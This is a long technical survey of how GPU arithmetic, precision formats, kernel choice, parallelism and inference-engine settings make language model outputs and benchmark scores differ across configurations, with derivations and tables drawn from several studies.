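Even with the same batch size, two GPU models can give different results because their matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, add in different ways. In *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) worked out the order of addition by filling a list with ones and replacing two of them with a huge number and its negative. Rounding erases any 1 that joins either of these before they cancel, so the final sum is the number of ones that join after the cancellation. Xie and colleagues reconstructed the complete order by repeating the test with the huge numbers in different positions.

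Researchers found that three generations of data-centre GPU add different numbers of products at a time. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) summarises earlier experiments showing that the same GPUs also keep different numbers of bits while adding.

| GPU | Products added at once | Steps to add 32 products | Bits kept while adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| A100 | 8 | 4 | 25 |
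| H100 | 16 | 2 | 26 |

At each step, the tensor core lines up the products and the running total with the largest of them, cuts off the bits that don't fit, and adds the rest as if they were integers. *Hawkeye* (2026) recovers this procedure for the A100's generation. Because integer addition is exact, the order within a group doesn't affect the result. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) checked this with an automated theorem prover. The result does depend on the group size and the number of bits kept. Suppose the running total is 1 and the next eight products are each 2⁻²⁴. A V100 cuts off all eight and returns 1. An A100 keeps one more bit, so it adds them all and returns 1 + 2⁻²¹, or about 1.0000005.

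Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, explain that tensor cores don't follow the IEEE 754 standard because rounding properly after every addition would need relatively expensive circuitry, and AI tolerates small errors. Xie and colleagues found that PyTorch's plain summation function added numbers in the same order on all three GPUs, but its matrix multiplications did not.

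Exponentials, reciprocals and square roots can also differ between GPUs, regardless of the order of addition. NVIDIA GPUs approximate them with lookup tables built into the chip, which differ between generations. Cankaya measured errors of up to two units in the last binary digit. Cankaya then copied these tables and the rules for tensor cores into software and reproduced the layers of a small Qwen model on an ordinary processor, matching an A100 bit for bit. The model's feed-forward layers also matched on an L40, an L40S and an H100. The differences between these GPUs are therefore predictable, given enough detail about the chip and the software.

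Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *CertiSum* that AMD's and NVIDIA's matrix units round intermediate results differently, so fixing the order of addition isn't enough to make them agree. The two vendors' GPUs also differ outside the matrix units. *Testing GPU Numerics* (2024) ran automatically generated numerical programs on both. In one program, the results disagreed when a small difference reached the function that computes remainders, and the disagreement grew with each pass through a loop. Only one of ten random inputs triggered it. These programs were not language models, but this result shows why a few matching outputs are weak evidence that two platforms agree.

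### Kernel selection, updates and the number of GPUs

The software also selects different kernels on different GPU models. A common rule is to divide sums into enough segments to occupy all the cores. For one multiplication, Cooper and colleagues found that this rule gave 2 segments on an A100 (108 cores), 8 on an L40S (142 cores) and 16 on an H100 (114 cores).

Other software times several candidate settings and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on the three GPUs, it chose the same settings for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one A100 changed the chosen settings for one shape, because two candidates were almost equally fast. A server that runs such a search when it starts could therefore give different results after a restart, even with the same hardware and software.

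Two GPU models sometimes give the same result by chance. Cooper and colleagues tested FP32 multiplications with cuBLAS on seven matrix shapes. An A100 and an L40S gave different results on all seven, but an A100 and an H100 differed on only four. On the other three, cuBLAS happened to select matching kernels. The results might no longer match if the matrix shape changes or the library is updated.

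Software updates vary in how much they change a model's results. On A100s, Cankaya found identical results with versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for GPUs. Between versions 11.8 and 12.1, the intermediate numbers in a 7-billion-parameter model differed by 1–5%. Cankaya attributes this to changes in which kernels the library chooses.

Large models often need several GPUs, and how the operator divides the model among them affects the order of addition. In tensor parallelism, the GPUs share each layer. A sum of 4,096 products might become two partial sums of 2,048 on two GPUs, or four of 1,024 on four. The GPUs then add their partial sums, and Rhyner and colleagues note that the communication library chooses the order according to the message size, the number of GPUs and the network that connects them. When they repeated a run of an 8-billion-parameter model on two GPUs,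 they got identical bits, but when they used four GPUs instead, some of the model's greedy next-token predictions changed. 18 times as many predictions changed in a 4-bit format as in BF16.

In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds complete layers and passes its results to the next GPU. This doesn't split any sum between GPUs, so it shouldn't change the result. Cankaya confirmed this with a Mistral model on one, two and four A100s. An evaluator who reports only "four GPUs" leaves out how the model was split across them, which can affect the result.

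Cankaya also ranks the causes by the size of their effect on the model's internal numbers. The number format matters most, followed by the attention software and then the GPU model. Batch size and the number of GPUs sharing a layer have smaller effects. But batch size can change from minute to minute while the others stay fixed, so it causes most of the variation that users of a single service see.

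### Inference engines, and bugs that look like rounding

An inference engine is the program that loads a model and generates text. Pape and colleagues counted 200 of them and compared five with Transformers, using the same weights, prompts, greedy decoding and H100 GPU, and a batch size of one. The engines still produced different text and different scores. Rounding caused some of these differences. For example, llama.cpp and Ollama add the products in matrix multiplications in FP32, while other engines may use less precision. When they compared the engines layer by layer, Pape and colleagues found that no single layer caused the differences. Small differences built up through the model until a different token had the highest probability.

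The largest differences came instead from how Ollama handled prompts and chose tokens. It added a start-of-text token to prompts even when the researchers had switched off its automatic formatting. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse earlier tokens, unless the user turned it off. Removing only the penalty raised one model's score on a mathematics test by almost 12 percentage points. Because these settings change the prompt or the decoding rule, the engine isn't running the test that the evaluator specified, and more precise arithmetic would not fix that.

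Cooper and colleagues had a similar problem. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, some GPUs received a different prompt from others, and up to 37.6% of prompts that would otherwise have matched gave different outputs. This looked like a hardware effect until they used the same date in every prompt.

Ties between tokens are harder to classify. If two tokens have exactly equal logits, PyTorch always chooses the one with the lower token ID. In the inference engine LMDeploy, the choice depends on the order in which parallel threads finish. Either token is a valid greedy choice, so the arithmetic isn't wrong, but the output isn't repeatable. Thread order does explain the variation here, though it affects the choice of token and not a sum.

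Software can also use a different precision from the one the evaluator chose. Cooper and colleagues switched off TF32 in PyTorch's settings. TF32 carries out nominal FP32 multiplications with only FP16's precision. The setting had no effect on kernels written in Triton, a popular language for GPU programs, which kept using TF32. Their errors were more than 100 times as large as with true FP32, even though each kernel rounded correctly for its format.

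The size of a difference doesn't show whether rounding or a bug caused it. A correct library update can change a model's internal numbers by several per cent, and Rhyner and colleagues warn that the usual tolerance tests could accept many incorrect kernels. The direction of the difference is a better clue, because Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimisation that consistently raised or lowered scores. A shift in the same direction across many tests therefore suggests a changed prompt or setting.

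An evaluator can check for the simplest causes by comparing the exact tokens that reach the model, then the decoding settings. If these match, the evaluator can feed the same text to both configurations and compare the logits at each position. Using the same text prevents an early change of token from affecting later comparisons. The most reliable check is to remove the suspected cause and rerun the test, as Pape and colleagues did with the extra token and Thinking Machines did with its kernels.

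## How a rounding difference becomes a different token

A rounding difference changes a model's text only if it reaches the logits through many layers of further arithmetic and then changes which token has the highest logit. Most differences reach the logits but don't change the top token, because its logit usually exceeds the next highest by much more than the error.

### How the error enters and grows

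For each token, a model passes a list of numbers, the hidden state, through its layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list, and a final matrix multiplication turns the result into logits. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) measured how far low precision moves the hidden state. As a reference, they ran five open models (8 to 32 billion parameters) in FP32 on an H100. They then ran the models in lower precision on the reference run's text, so that a different token choice couldn't add to the difference.

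The error at any layer combines error from the layers below it, error in the cached results for earlier tokens, and new error from the layer's own calculations. Most of the new error arises when a kernel rounds an FP32 result to BF16 for storage.

Zhu and colleagues confirmed the role of storage by replaying single operations with recorded inputs in two ways. One used the ordinary BF16 kernel, and the other rounded only the inputs and outputs to BF16 and did everything in between in FP32. The two versions had nearly the same error for every kernel except attention, because the attention kernel also rounds partway through and silently used TF32 for some multiplications.

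Their conclusion that disagreement between GPUs comes from storage and not arithmetic is only half of the explanation. Storage can enlarge a difference between two BF16 runs but can't create one, so something else, such as a different order of addition, has to come first. The experiment compared BF16 with FP32, not two BF16 runs with each other. BF16's error was about the same size on an A100, an H100 and AMD's MI300X, but errors of similar size can still shift the logits in different directions.

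In Qwen3-14B, the mean squared error of the hidden state grew roughly exponentially with depth, and some layers contributed far more than others. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found slower growth in TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and 22 layers. The distance between its BF16 and FP16 hidden states grew about linearly, from 0.002 after the first layer to 0.93 after the last. Much of that growth came from the hidden state getting larger. As a share of the hidden state's size, the distance was 0.39% after the first layer and stayed below 1.3% throughout.

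A very small difference may also disappear. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B in FP32 and made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt. Most of these changes had no effect on the final hidden state because rounding erased them. A few persisted through the early layers and grew in the later ones. Larger changes outweighed the rounding error, and the model responded to them in a more orderly way.

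Islam and colleagues call the middle range chaotic and report growth factors above a million. These factors can be large even when the drift is small, because each is a small jump divided by a far smaller change in the input. For 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset, the largest drift they report in the final hidden state is about 0.0001.

### Restoring precision bit by bit

To find out how much error a model can tolerate, Zhu and colleagues ran their models in FP32 but kept only a chosen number of significand bits in every number that a kernel stored. They tried every setting from 3 to 22 bits, where BF16 stores 7 and FP32 stores 23. At each setting, the models answered 200 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, reasoning for up to 4,096 tokens. The number of answers that differed from the reference fell as the number of bits rose, and it was almost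 zero well before 23 bits.

Small errors in the final hidden state rarely changed the answer, but changes became much more common once the error passed a certain level.

The threshold isn't sharp, though. On a broader set of 4,500 questions, switching Qwen3-14B from BF16 to FP16 cut the squared error about 50-fold but only halved the share of changed answers, from 8% to 4%. Many of the answers that still changed at high precision were to questions where the model went back and forth between options or fell into a loop. Each question seems to have its own threshold, which depends on how close the model's choices are.

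### When greedy decoding has to pick the same token

Suppose the top token has logit $z_1$ and a rival has logit $z_v$. A change of configuration moves them by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_v$, so the new gap is

$$(z_1+\delta_1)-(z_v+\delta_v) = (z_1-z_v)-(\delta_v-\delta_1)$$

The rival overtakes only if $\delta_v-\delta_1$ is larger than the original gap, which is the exact condition that Du and colleagues give for a token flip. If no logit moves by more than $e$, the worst case is that the top token falls by $e$ and the rival rises by $e$. The gap then shrinks by $2e$. Every rival starts at least the top-two margin $m$ behind, so

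$$m > 2e \;\Rightarrow\; \text{greedy decoding picks the same token}$$

In the earlier example, "I" had a logit of 12 and "Sure" had 11. The margin is 1, so greedy decoding still picks "I" if every logit changes by less than 0.5. If the margin is large enough at every step, the whole response stays the same, because each step picks the same token and so gives the next step the same input.

The token can stay the same even when the margin is below $2e$, because the two logits may move in the same direction. Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect. Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro (2026), in *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference*, studied a small GPT-2 model and found that rounding noise from its feed-forward layers reached the logits mostly as a uniform shift. Noise in the final matrix multiplication did more harm because it affected tokens unequally. The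 condition is also conservative because $e$ has to cover the whole vocabulary, and Du and colleagues note that the largest errors rarely fall on the top two tokens.

### One step in BF16

Yuan and colleagues give the probabilities from two BF16 runs at the point where their answers to the same question diverged:

| Token | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |
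| "need" | 3.18% | 3.39% |

At temperature 1, the gap between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the first run, "know" leads "have" by ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125. In the second run the two are practically tied, so the gap has changed by about 0.125, which is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32.

Yuan and colleagues don't report the logits, but they were probably in this range, with the logit for "know" landing one BF16 step lower in the second run. "Have" leads "need" by about 2.625, or 21 steps, in both runs, which suggests that only "know" moved relative to the rest. If so, the smallest change BF16 allows at this size was enough to change the text.

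The coarse steps also make exact ties more common, because two slightly different logits can round to the same number.

### How close the margins are

Du and colleagues gave TinyLlama 100 maths word problems in BF16 and in FP16 on the same GPU, with greedy decoding and at most 256 tokens per response. The two formats produced different texts on 59 problems. At the first token that differed, the median margin between the top two tokens was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases the two were exactly tied. On the problems where the texts agreed, the median margin at comparable steps was about 5.9.

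The first figure doesn't quite match the count of ties, because 30 zeros among 59 values make the median exactly zero. Du and colleagues report zero elsewhere, and another of their tables lists a margin of 0.039. If 0.039 is the mean, the 29 cases that weren't ties had an average margin of about 0.08, close to one BF16 step for logits between 8 and 32. All of these figures are less than 2% of 5.9.

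Part of this contrast is built into the comparison, because a token can change only where the margin is small compared with the error, whereas the steps from matching texts were picked at random. A more informative result is that the error was no larger on the problems where the texts diverged. The distance between the two hidden states after the last layer averaged 1.02 for those problems and 1.14 for the others. A typical logit moved by only about 0.026. In this experiment, the size of the margin, not the size of the error, determined which texts changed.

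Islam and colleagues measured margins on harmful requests just before the model chose the first token of its response. The margin averaged about 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 requests, and about the same for GPT-OSS-20B on ten. In FP32, their tiny changes to the prompt's numbers left both averages unchanged to four decimal places. In BF16, 0.62 would be only about five steps for logits between 16 and 32, and some requests must have below-average margins.

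Higher precision, such as FP32, makes near-exact ties between two tokens rarer, but it can't make the choice of token stable when one occurs. Islam and colleagues created such a tie and tested a fine grid of changes to the input, each about 10⁻¹⁰ from the next. Neighbouring points on the grid gave different tokens about 16% of the time.

### The final layer and the rest of the network

Zhu and colleagues argue that the error must be reduced across most of the network. Even 1% of BF16's squared error exceeded their threshold, so correcting the one or two worst layers would not be enough. Du and colleagues emphasize the final matrix multiplication, where they think a close choice between tokens changes.

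They tested this by repeating only the final multiplication in FP32 whenever the margin was below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of steps. This small change raised the number of matching texts from 41 to 63 out of 100, eliminating just over a third of the mismatches. When they did all the arithmetic in FP32 but kept the weights in two different 16-bit formats, 88 texts matched. With FP32 throughout, all 100 did.

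In another test, Du and colleagues took 34 cases in which the token still changed when they recomputed that step from scratch. They replaced the hidden state at one point in the BF16 run with its FP16 counterpart, then finished the computation in BF16. The model switched to the FP16 token in about 36% of cases when they made the replacement before the last layer, 65% when they made it after the last layer, and 71% when they made it after the final normalisation. Rounding near the end of the network often determined the token, even when the values from earlier layers were more precise.

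The cache also affected which token the model chose. When Du and colleagues gave the BF16 model the FP16 run's cached results, it switched to the FP16 token in 28 of the 59 mismatches. This supports Zhu and colleagues' finding that errors from earlier tokens carry over into later ones.

The two accounts are compatible because the experiments test different things. Zhu and colleagues tested how much error a model can accumulate before its final answer changes, often after hundreds of tokens, while Du and colleagues tested which part of the network changes the outcome of a single close decision. Error can build up throughout the network without changing anything until the last step.

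The final layer does not explain every divergence. The FP32 correction stopped helping at a batch size of 8, and it fixed only one text in 100 when every linear layer used FP8. It also did not help some Qwen models, whose texts often diverged within the first ten tokens. The batch size limit matters most to evaluators who test a model on a shared server.

### How one changed token affects the rest

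After a token flip, the two runs are no longer processing the same text. One response might continue "I know that" and the other "I have to". Removing all rounding error from that point on would not make the responses match again, because the model would still be predicting each next token from different text.

Of the 59 pairs of texts that diverged in the test by Du and colleagues, 24 differed in length. The average difference was 34 tokens and the largest was 236, with responses capped at 256. The two formats produced the same final number on 58 of the 100 problems, more than the 41 on which they produced the same text.

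Long responses are more likely to change, mainly because they contain more tokens that could flip. If each token has a probability $q$ of flipping, and the flips are independent, the chance that $n$ tokens all stay the same is $(1-q)^n$. With $q$ at 0.1%, that chance is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and less than 0.01% for 10,000.

Close decisions are also more common in reasoning models. Yuan and colleagues found that the top two tokens often had almost equal probabilities in these models. Du and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models of the same size. Margins below 0.001 were 1.7 times as common in the reasoning models, and the share of texts that matched was 10 to 15 percentage points lower. One plausible reason is that there are many equally good ways to phrase the next step in a chain of reasoning.

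Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of maths problems in 12 configurations with different GPU types, GPU counts and batch sizes. In BF16, the model produced at least two different outputs for over 90% of the problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32. A short refusal has few tokens at which outputs can diverge, but a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before refusing or complying will probably word its reasoning differently in another BF16 configuration.

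### What changes under random sampling

Greedy decoding turns a small change in the logits into either no change at all or a completely different token. When an evaluator samples at random, a small change in the logits only makes a small change in the odds. Suppose the model gives token $i$ probability $p_i$, and a new configuration moves its logit by $\delta_i$. At temperature 1, the new probability is

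$$q_i = \frac{p_i e^{\delta_i}}{\sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In this case it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} = \ln\sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j}-\sum_i p_i\delta_i \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta)$$

The approximation holds when the $\delta_i$ are small. Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro use a similar expansion. The variance weights each token's error by its probability, so errors on very unlikely tokens add little to it. Shifting every logit by the same amount has no effect, because the variance is then zero. If no logit moves by more than $e$, the variance is at most $e^2$.

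Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a limit on probabilities. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logit error, the probability of any outcome can change by at most about $\sigma/2$. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, the logit of one token with a probability of about a half moved by 0.125, so $\sigma$ is about 0.0625 and the limit is 3.1 percentage points. The probability of "know" fell by 3.1 points, from 49.75% to 46.64%, and greedy decoding chose a different token as a result.

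The divergences add up over a whole response, so the total for $n$ tokens is at most $n\sigma^2/2$, where $\sigma$ is the largest value at any step. The probability of any outcome, including a refusal, can then change by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{n}/2$. The table shows this limit for two values of $\sigma$. The smaller is the typical logit change that Du and colleagues measured between BF16 and FP16, and the larger comes from the "know" example. Neither value comes from a safety test, so the limits in the table are only illustrations.

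| Tokens | Limit with σ = 0.026 | Limit with σ = 0.0625 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 4.1 points | 9.9 points |
| 100 | 13 points | 31 points |
| 1,000 | 41 points | 99 points |
| 10,000 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

This limit is a strong guarantee for a one-letter answer but almost no guarantee for thousands of tokens of reasoning. Only the tokens that determine the outcome count toward the limit. If the first ten tokens determine whether a response is a refusal, the limit for ten tokens applies, however long the response is.

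Actual changes are probably much smaller than these limits, because the small changes at every step would all have to favor the same outcome to reach them, and most tokens are not close decisions. A small change $\delta$ in one token's logit changes its probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.125, that is 3.1 percentage points for a token at 50% but only 0.12 points for one at 99%.

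Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, observed this pattern when they ran prompts 50 times in BF16 alongside different sets of other requests. They tracked the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, partly because many of the tokens had almost no chance of being chosen. Only about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but probabilities between about 20% and 80% changed the most.

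Fu and colleagues found similar variation across four types of GPU and across models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They suggest that an evaluator could estimate a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities in a single run. They also found that variation increased as batches grew from 2 to 16 requests. Yuan and colleagues compared batches of 8, 16 and 32 and found less variation in the larger ones, so neither small nor large batches reliably reduce variation.

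Two common sampling settings weaken the guarantee. A temperature below 1 magnifies the logit errors, because the software divides every logit by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the limits in the table double. Many evaluators also use top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set level, such as 95%. A tiny change in the probabilities can add or remove a token, and the formula above doesn't cover this.

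## How far benchmark answers and scores move across hardware and precision

The most detailed measurements of how rounding affects test results come from benchmarks in mathematics, coding and question answering, not from safety tests. When a model runs in BF16, changing the configuration alters most long outputs but a smaller share of final answers. On tests with hundreds of questions, the score usually moves by no more than a few percentage points.

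### One test in twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-Qwen-7B) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-Llama-8B), with a limit of 32,768 output tokens per problem. The other two were ordinary chat models with a limit of 2,048. The team ran all four on AIME 2024 (30 hard competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

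The researchers ran every test with greedy decoding in BF16, FP16 and FP32. At each precision, they used 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, FP32 |
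|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

On the coding tests, the standard deviation in BF16 ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 points. FP32 had the smallest standard deviation, or tied for it, in all 20 combinations of model and test, and it never exceeded 0.8 points. FP16 usually varied less than BF16, but it varied more in three of the 20 combinations.

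The 9.15 points is a standard deviation, though people often quote it as the gap between the best and worst scores, which is larger. On the six A100 configurations, R1-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems in BF16 (36.7% to 53.3%). In FP32 it solved 13 every time. The L40S results varied more. With four L40S GPUs, the standard deviation across the three batch sizes alone was 13.5 points, so the best and worst scores must have been at least seven problems, or 23 points, apart.

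Yuan and colleagues found that no GPU type, GPU count or batch size consistently gave the steadiest scores. Token probabilities varied slightly more on A100s than on L40S GPUs, yet R1-Qwen-7B's AIME scores varied about half as much on the A100s. They write on the project page for the published version, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), that using more GPUs changes the results but does not make them more accurate.

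Response length changed too. In BF16, the length of R1-Qwen-7B's response to the same AIME problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across configurations, compared with 100 to 200 for the chat models. A response can therefore finish in one configuration and reach the token limit in another.

Some outputs still differed under FP32. On the hard coding problems, 30% of R1-Llama-8B's outputs were not identical across the 12 configurations, though its score had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. Yuan and colleagues give two figures for the share of R1-Qwen-7B's FP32 outputs that differed on MATH500, 2.2% in their discussion and 5.8% in their full results.

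### Why the 30-problem test moves so much

A few changed answers can move an AIME score a lot because each problem is worth 3.33 points, compared with 0.2 points on MATH500. On the six A100 configurations, R1-Qwen-7B's BF16 scores on MATH500 ranged from 85.4% to 88.6%. The difference is 16 problems, which would be more than half of AIME.

Test length explains only part of the contrast. If answers change independently, the standard deviation of a score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of problems, so going from 30 problems to 500 would reduce it from 9.15 points to about 2.2. The actual figure was 1.04. The model probably also has fewer borderline problems on MATH500, where it solves nearly nine in ten, than on AIME, where it solves fewer than half with greedy decoding. The standard deviation on AIME is about the same as for thirty tosses of a fair coin (9.1 points),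 so a single BF16 run of this model on AIME is a very poor measurement.

### Averaging over random samples

Yuan and colleagues repeated the two mathematics tests on the six A100 configurations with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7. They averaged 16 or 64 responses to each AIME problem and four to each MATH500 problem. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME in BF16, averaging reduced the standard deviation across configurations from 5.4 points with one greedy response to 1.7 with 16 samples and 0.4 with 64. On MATH500, the standard deviation was between 0.3 and 0.6 points for all four models.

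FP32 was less clearly better here. In two of the 12 comparisons, it varied more than BF16:

| Model and test | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME, 64 samples | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME, 16 samples | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the R1-Qwen-7B result to the small test and the randomness of sampling, and the size of the variation supports this. With scores averaged over 64 responses to each of 30 problems, random sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points, more than they observed with either format.

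Under sampling, a rounding difference seems to act much like a new random seed. Qwen2.5-7B scored exactly 11.46% on AIME in all six FP32 configurations with 16 samples, which suggests that the researchers reused the same seeds and that rounding didn't change the sampled tokens. In BF16, a small shift in the probabilities can change one sampled token, and the rest of the response then differs. Averaging removes this variation as long as rounding doesn't favour right or wrong answers, and there is little sign that it does. R1-Llama-8B scored about one point higher in BF16 than in FP32 on MATH500, but about one point lower on AIME with 64 samples.

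The sampling results also show that a repeatable score can be unrepresentative. With greedy decoding in FP32, R1-Qwen-7B scored 43.3% on AIME in every A100 configuration, but it averaged about 54% over 64 samples in FP32. The scores can differ because greedy decoding and sampling are different tests, but an evaluator who saw six identical scores of 43.3% might trust that number too much.

### How often individual answers change

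A benchmark score doesn't show how many individual answers changed between runs. Zhu and colleagues counted these changes on 4,500 problems from ten existing datasets, split equally among medicine, law and finance. They ran five models with greedy decoding on an A100, an H100 and AMD's MI300X, allowing up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning before the final answer. They compared every answer with the one from an FP32 run on the H100. The table shows the share of answers that differed, averaged over the three GPUs.

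| Model | BF16 | FP16 | TF32 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.70% | 4.90% | 2.87% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.03% | 3.84% | 2.11% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.18% | 4.50% | 2.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.53% | 3.82% | 1.97% | 0.01% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13.90% | 6.03% | 3.77% | 0.01% |

The FP32 rate is less than one problem in 4,500. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhu and colleagues give a maximum of 0.11%, which is still only about five problems in 4,500.

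The averages in the BF16 column measure how often answers differ from the FP32 reference, so they don't show how often two GPUs disagree with each other. Suppose the BF16 answers from an A100 and an H100 each differ from the reference on 10% of problems. The two GPUs agree everywhere if they give the same new answers to the same problems, but they disagree on 20% if the changes fall on entirely different problems. The FP32 column is closer to a real hardware comparison, because the reference is also in FP32 and only the GPU changes.

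These rates also overstate how many answers changed from right to wrong or back, because they include changes from one wrong answer to another. Zhu and colleagues treat an unreadable or cut-off response as a separate answer, so running out of tokens in one run but not the other counts as a changed answer. Many changes occur on questions where the model is uncertain which option to choose, so an easier set of questions would probably give lower rates with the same models and GPUs.

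### Different texts with the same result

When Du and colleagues switched between BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU, 49% to 100% of the outputs changed, depending on the model and benchmark. TinyLlama's outputs changed more often on two coding benchmarks (64% and 70% of problems) than on mathematics word problems (59%). For Qwen2.5-7B, every pair of outputs diverged at the first token. Repeated runs in the same format matched exactly, so the differences came from the format alone.

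Most of the changed programs still got the same test results. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark that runs each program against a set of tests, Qwen2.5-3B produced the same text in both formats for only 26.2% of problems, but the test results agreed for 97.6%. A program can use different variable names or comments and still be correct.

Mathematics answers were more affected. When the same model answered 100 math word problems, 19 of its answers changed between correct and incorrect. Digits were eight times as common among the changed tokens as among tokens overall, and a single wrong digit can make a calculation wrong.

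However, the 19% figure is not a reliable guide to the typical rate, because Qwen2.5-3B answered these problems without its usual chat formatting and solved only 27 or 28 of them. Llama-3.2-3B, which did have its usual formatting, solved 66%, and only 2% of its answers switched between correct and incorrect. More capable models may well give steadier answers to the same questions, but Du and colleagues rightly say that establishing this would require testing a broader set of models.

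### How a stable score hides changed answers

Qwen2.5-3B's 19 changed answers had almost no effect on its score. It solved nine problems only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so its accuracy was 27% in one format and 28% in the other. In general, if $b$ answers out of $N$ become wrong and $c$ become right, then

$$\text{change in score} = \frac{c-b}{N}, \qquad \text{share of results that changed} = \frac{b+c}{N}$$

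A benchmark score can stay the same even when many answers change. Zhu and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits, on 1,273 medical exam questions. About 185 answers (14.5%) differed from those in an FP32 run of the same compressed weights, but accuracy was 72.43% in both runs.

*Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect systematically in diffusion language models. These models start with masked text and fill in many tokens in parallel over several steps, whereas an ordinary language model writes one token at a time. The researchers ran two 8-billion-parameter models in BF16, FP16 and INT8 (an 8-bit integer format) and compared the formats in pairs.

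| | Question answering (3 benchmarks) | Coding (2 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the score | 0.05–0.3 points | 0.6–2.0 points |
| Items that changed between correct and incorrect | 0.6–1.9% | 5–9% |
| Code texts that differed | – | 34–52% |

Changing the GPU type had a similar effect. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, one model was exactly as accurate on both GPU types, but 0.6% of its individual results differed.

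Some changes don't show up even when each answer is marked correct or incorrect. On a set of school science questions, the model's chosen option differed across the three formats 2.3% of the time, but its correctness differed only 1.3% of the time. In the other cases where the option changed, the model switched from one wrong option to another.

Fang and colleagues also report that batch size changed the result on 12% of the questions in PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Rounding is probably not the main cause, because their models score each option with random samples, and batch size here means the number of samples processed together. Changing only the random seed also altered 12% of the answers, while ten runs with the same seed and settings were identical. These rates may not apply to ordinary language models, which generate text differently. However, changed answers can cancel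 out in any test that reports only an average.

### Score gaps between inference engines

Scores differ much more when evaluators switch inference engines, but most of the largest gap is unrelated to rounding. Pape and colleagues compared engines using models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, all in FP16. The largest gap they found was 16.6 points on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 mathematics word problems, where R1-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with Transformers and 61.9% with Ollama. The model's answers differed between the two engines on 27% of the problems.

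Ollama's extra prompt token and repetition penalty explain most of the gap. Removing the token alone raised the score by 7.4 points, and removing the penalty raised it by almost 12. Another engine, LMDeploy, had added the same token, and its score rose from 73.5% to 78.2% without it. After that correction, every engine except Ollama scored between 78.2% and 78.5%.

Numerical differences were easier to see on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions worth about half a point each. Qwen3 4B is a useful case because neither of Ollama's settings affected its overall score on this test. Its scores still ranged from 34.8% to 38.9% across the six programs, a difference of about eight questions. Pape and colleagues also switched off individual optimisations for R1-Qwen-7B:

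- **Prefix caching** changed the GPQA score by 3.5 points in Ollama but by only 0.5 in llama.cpp.
- **Tie-breaking in LMDeploy** changed it by 3.5 points when the researchers made the engine follow PyTorch's fixed rule.

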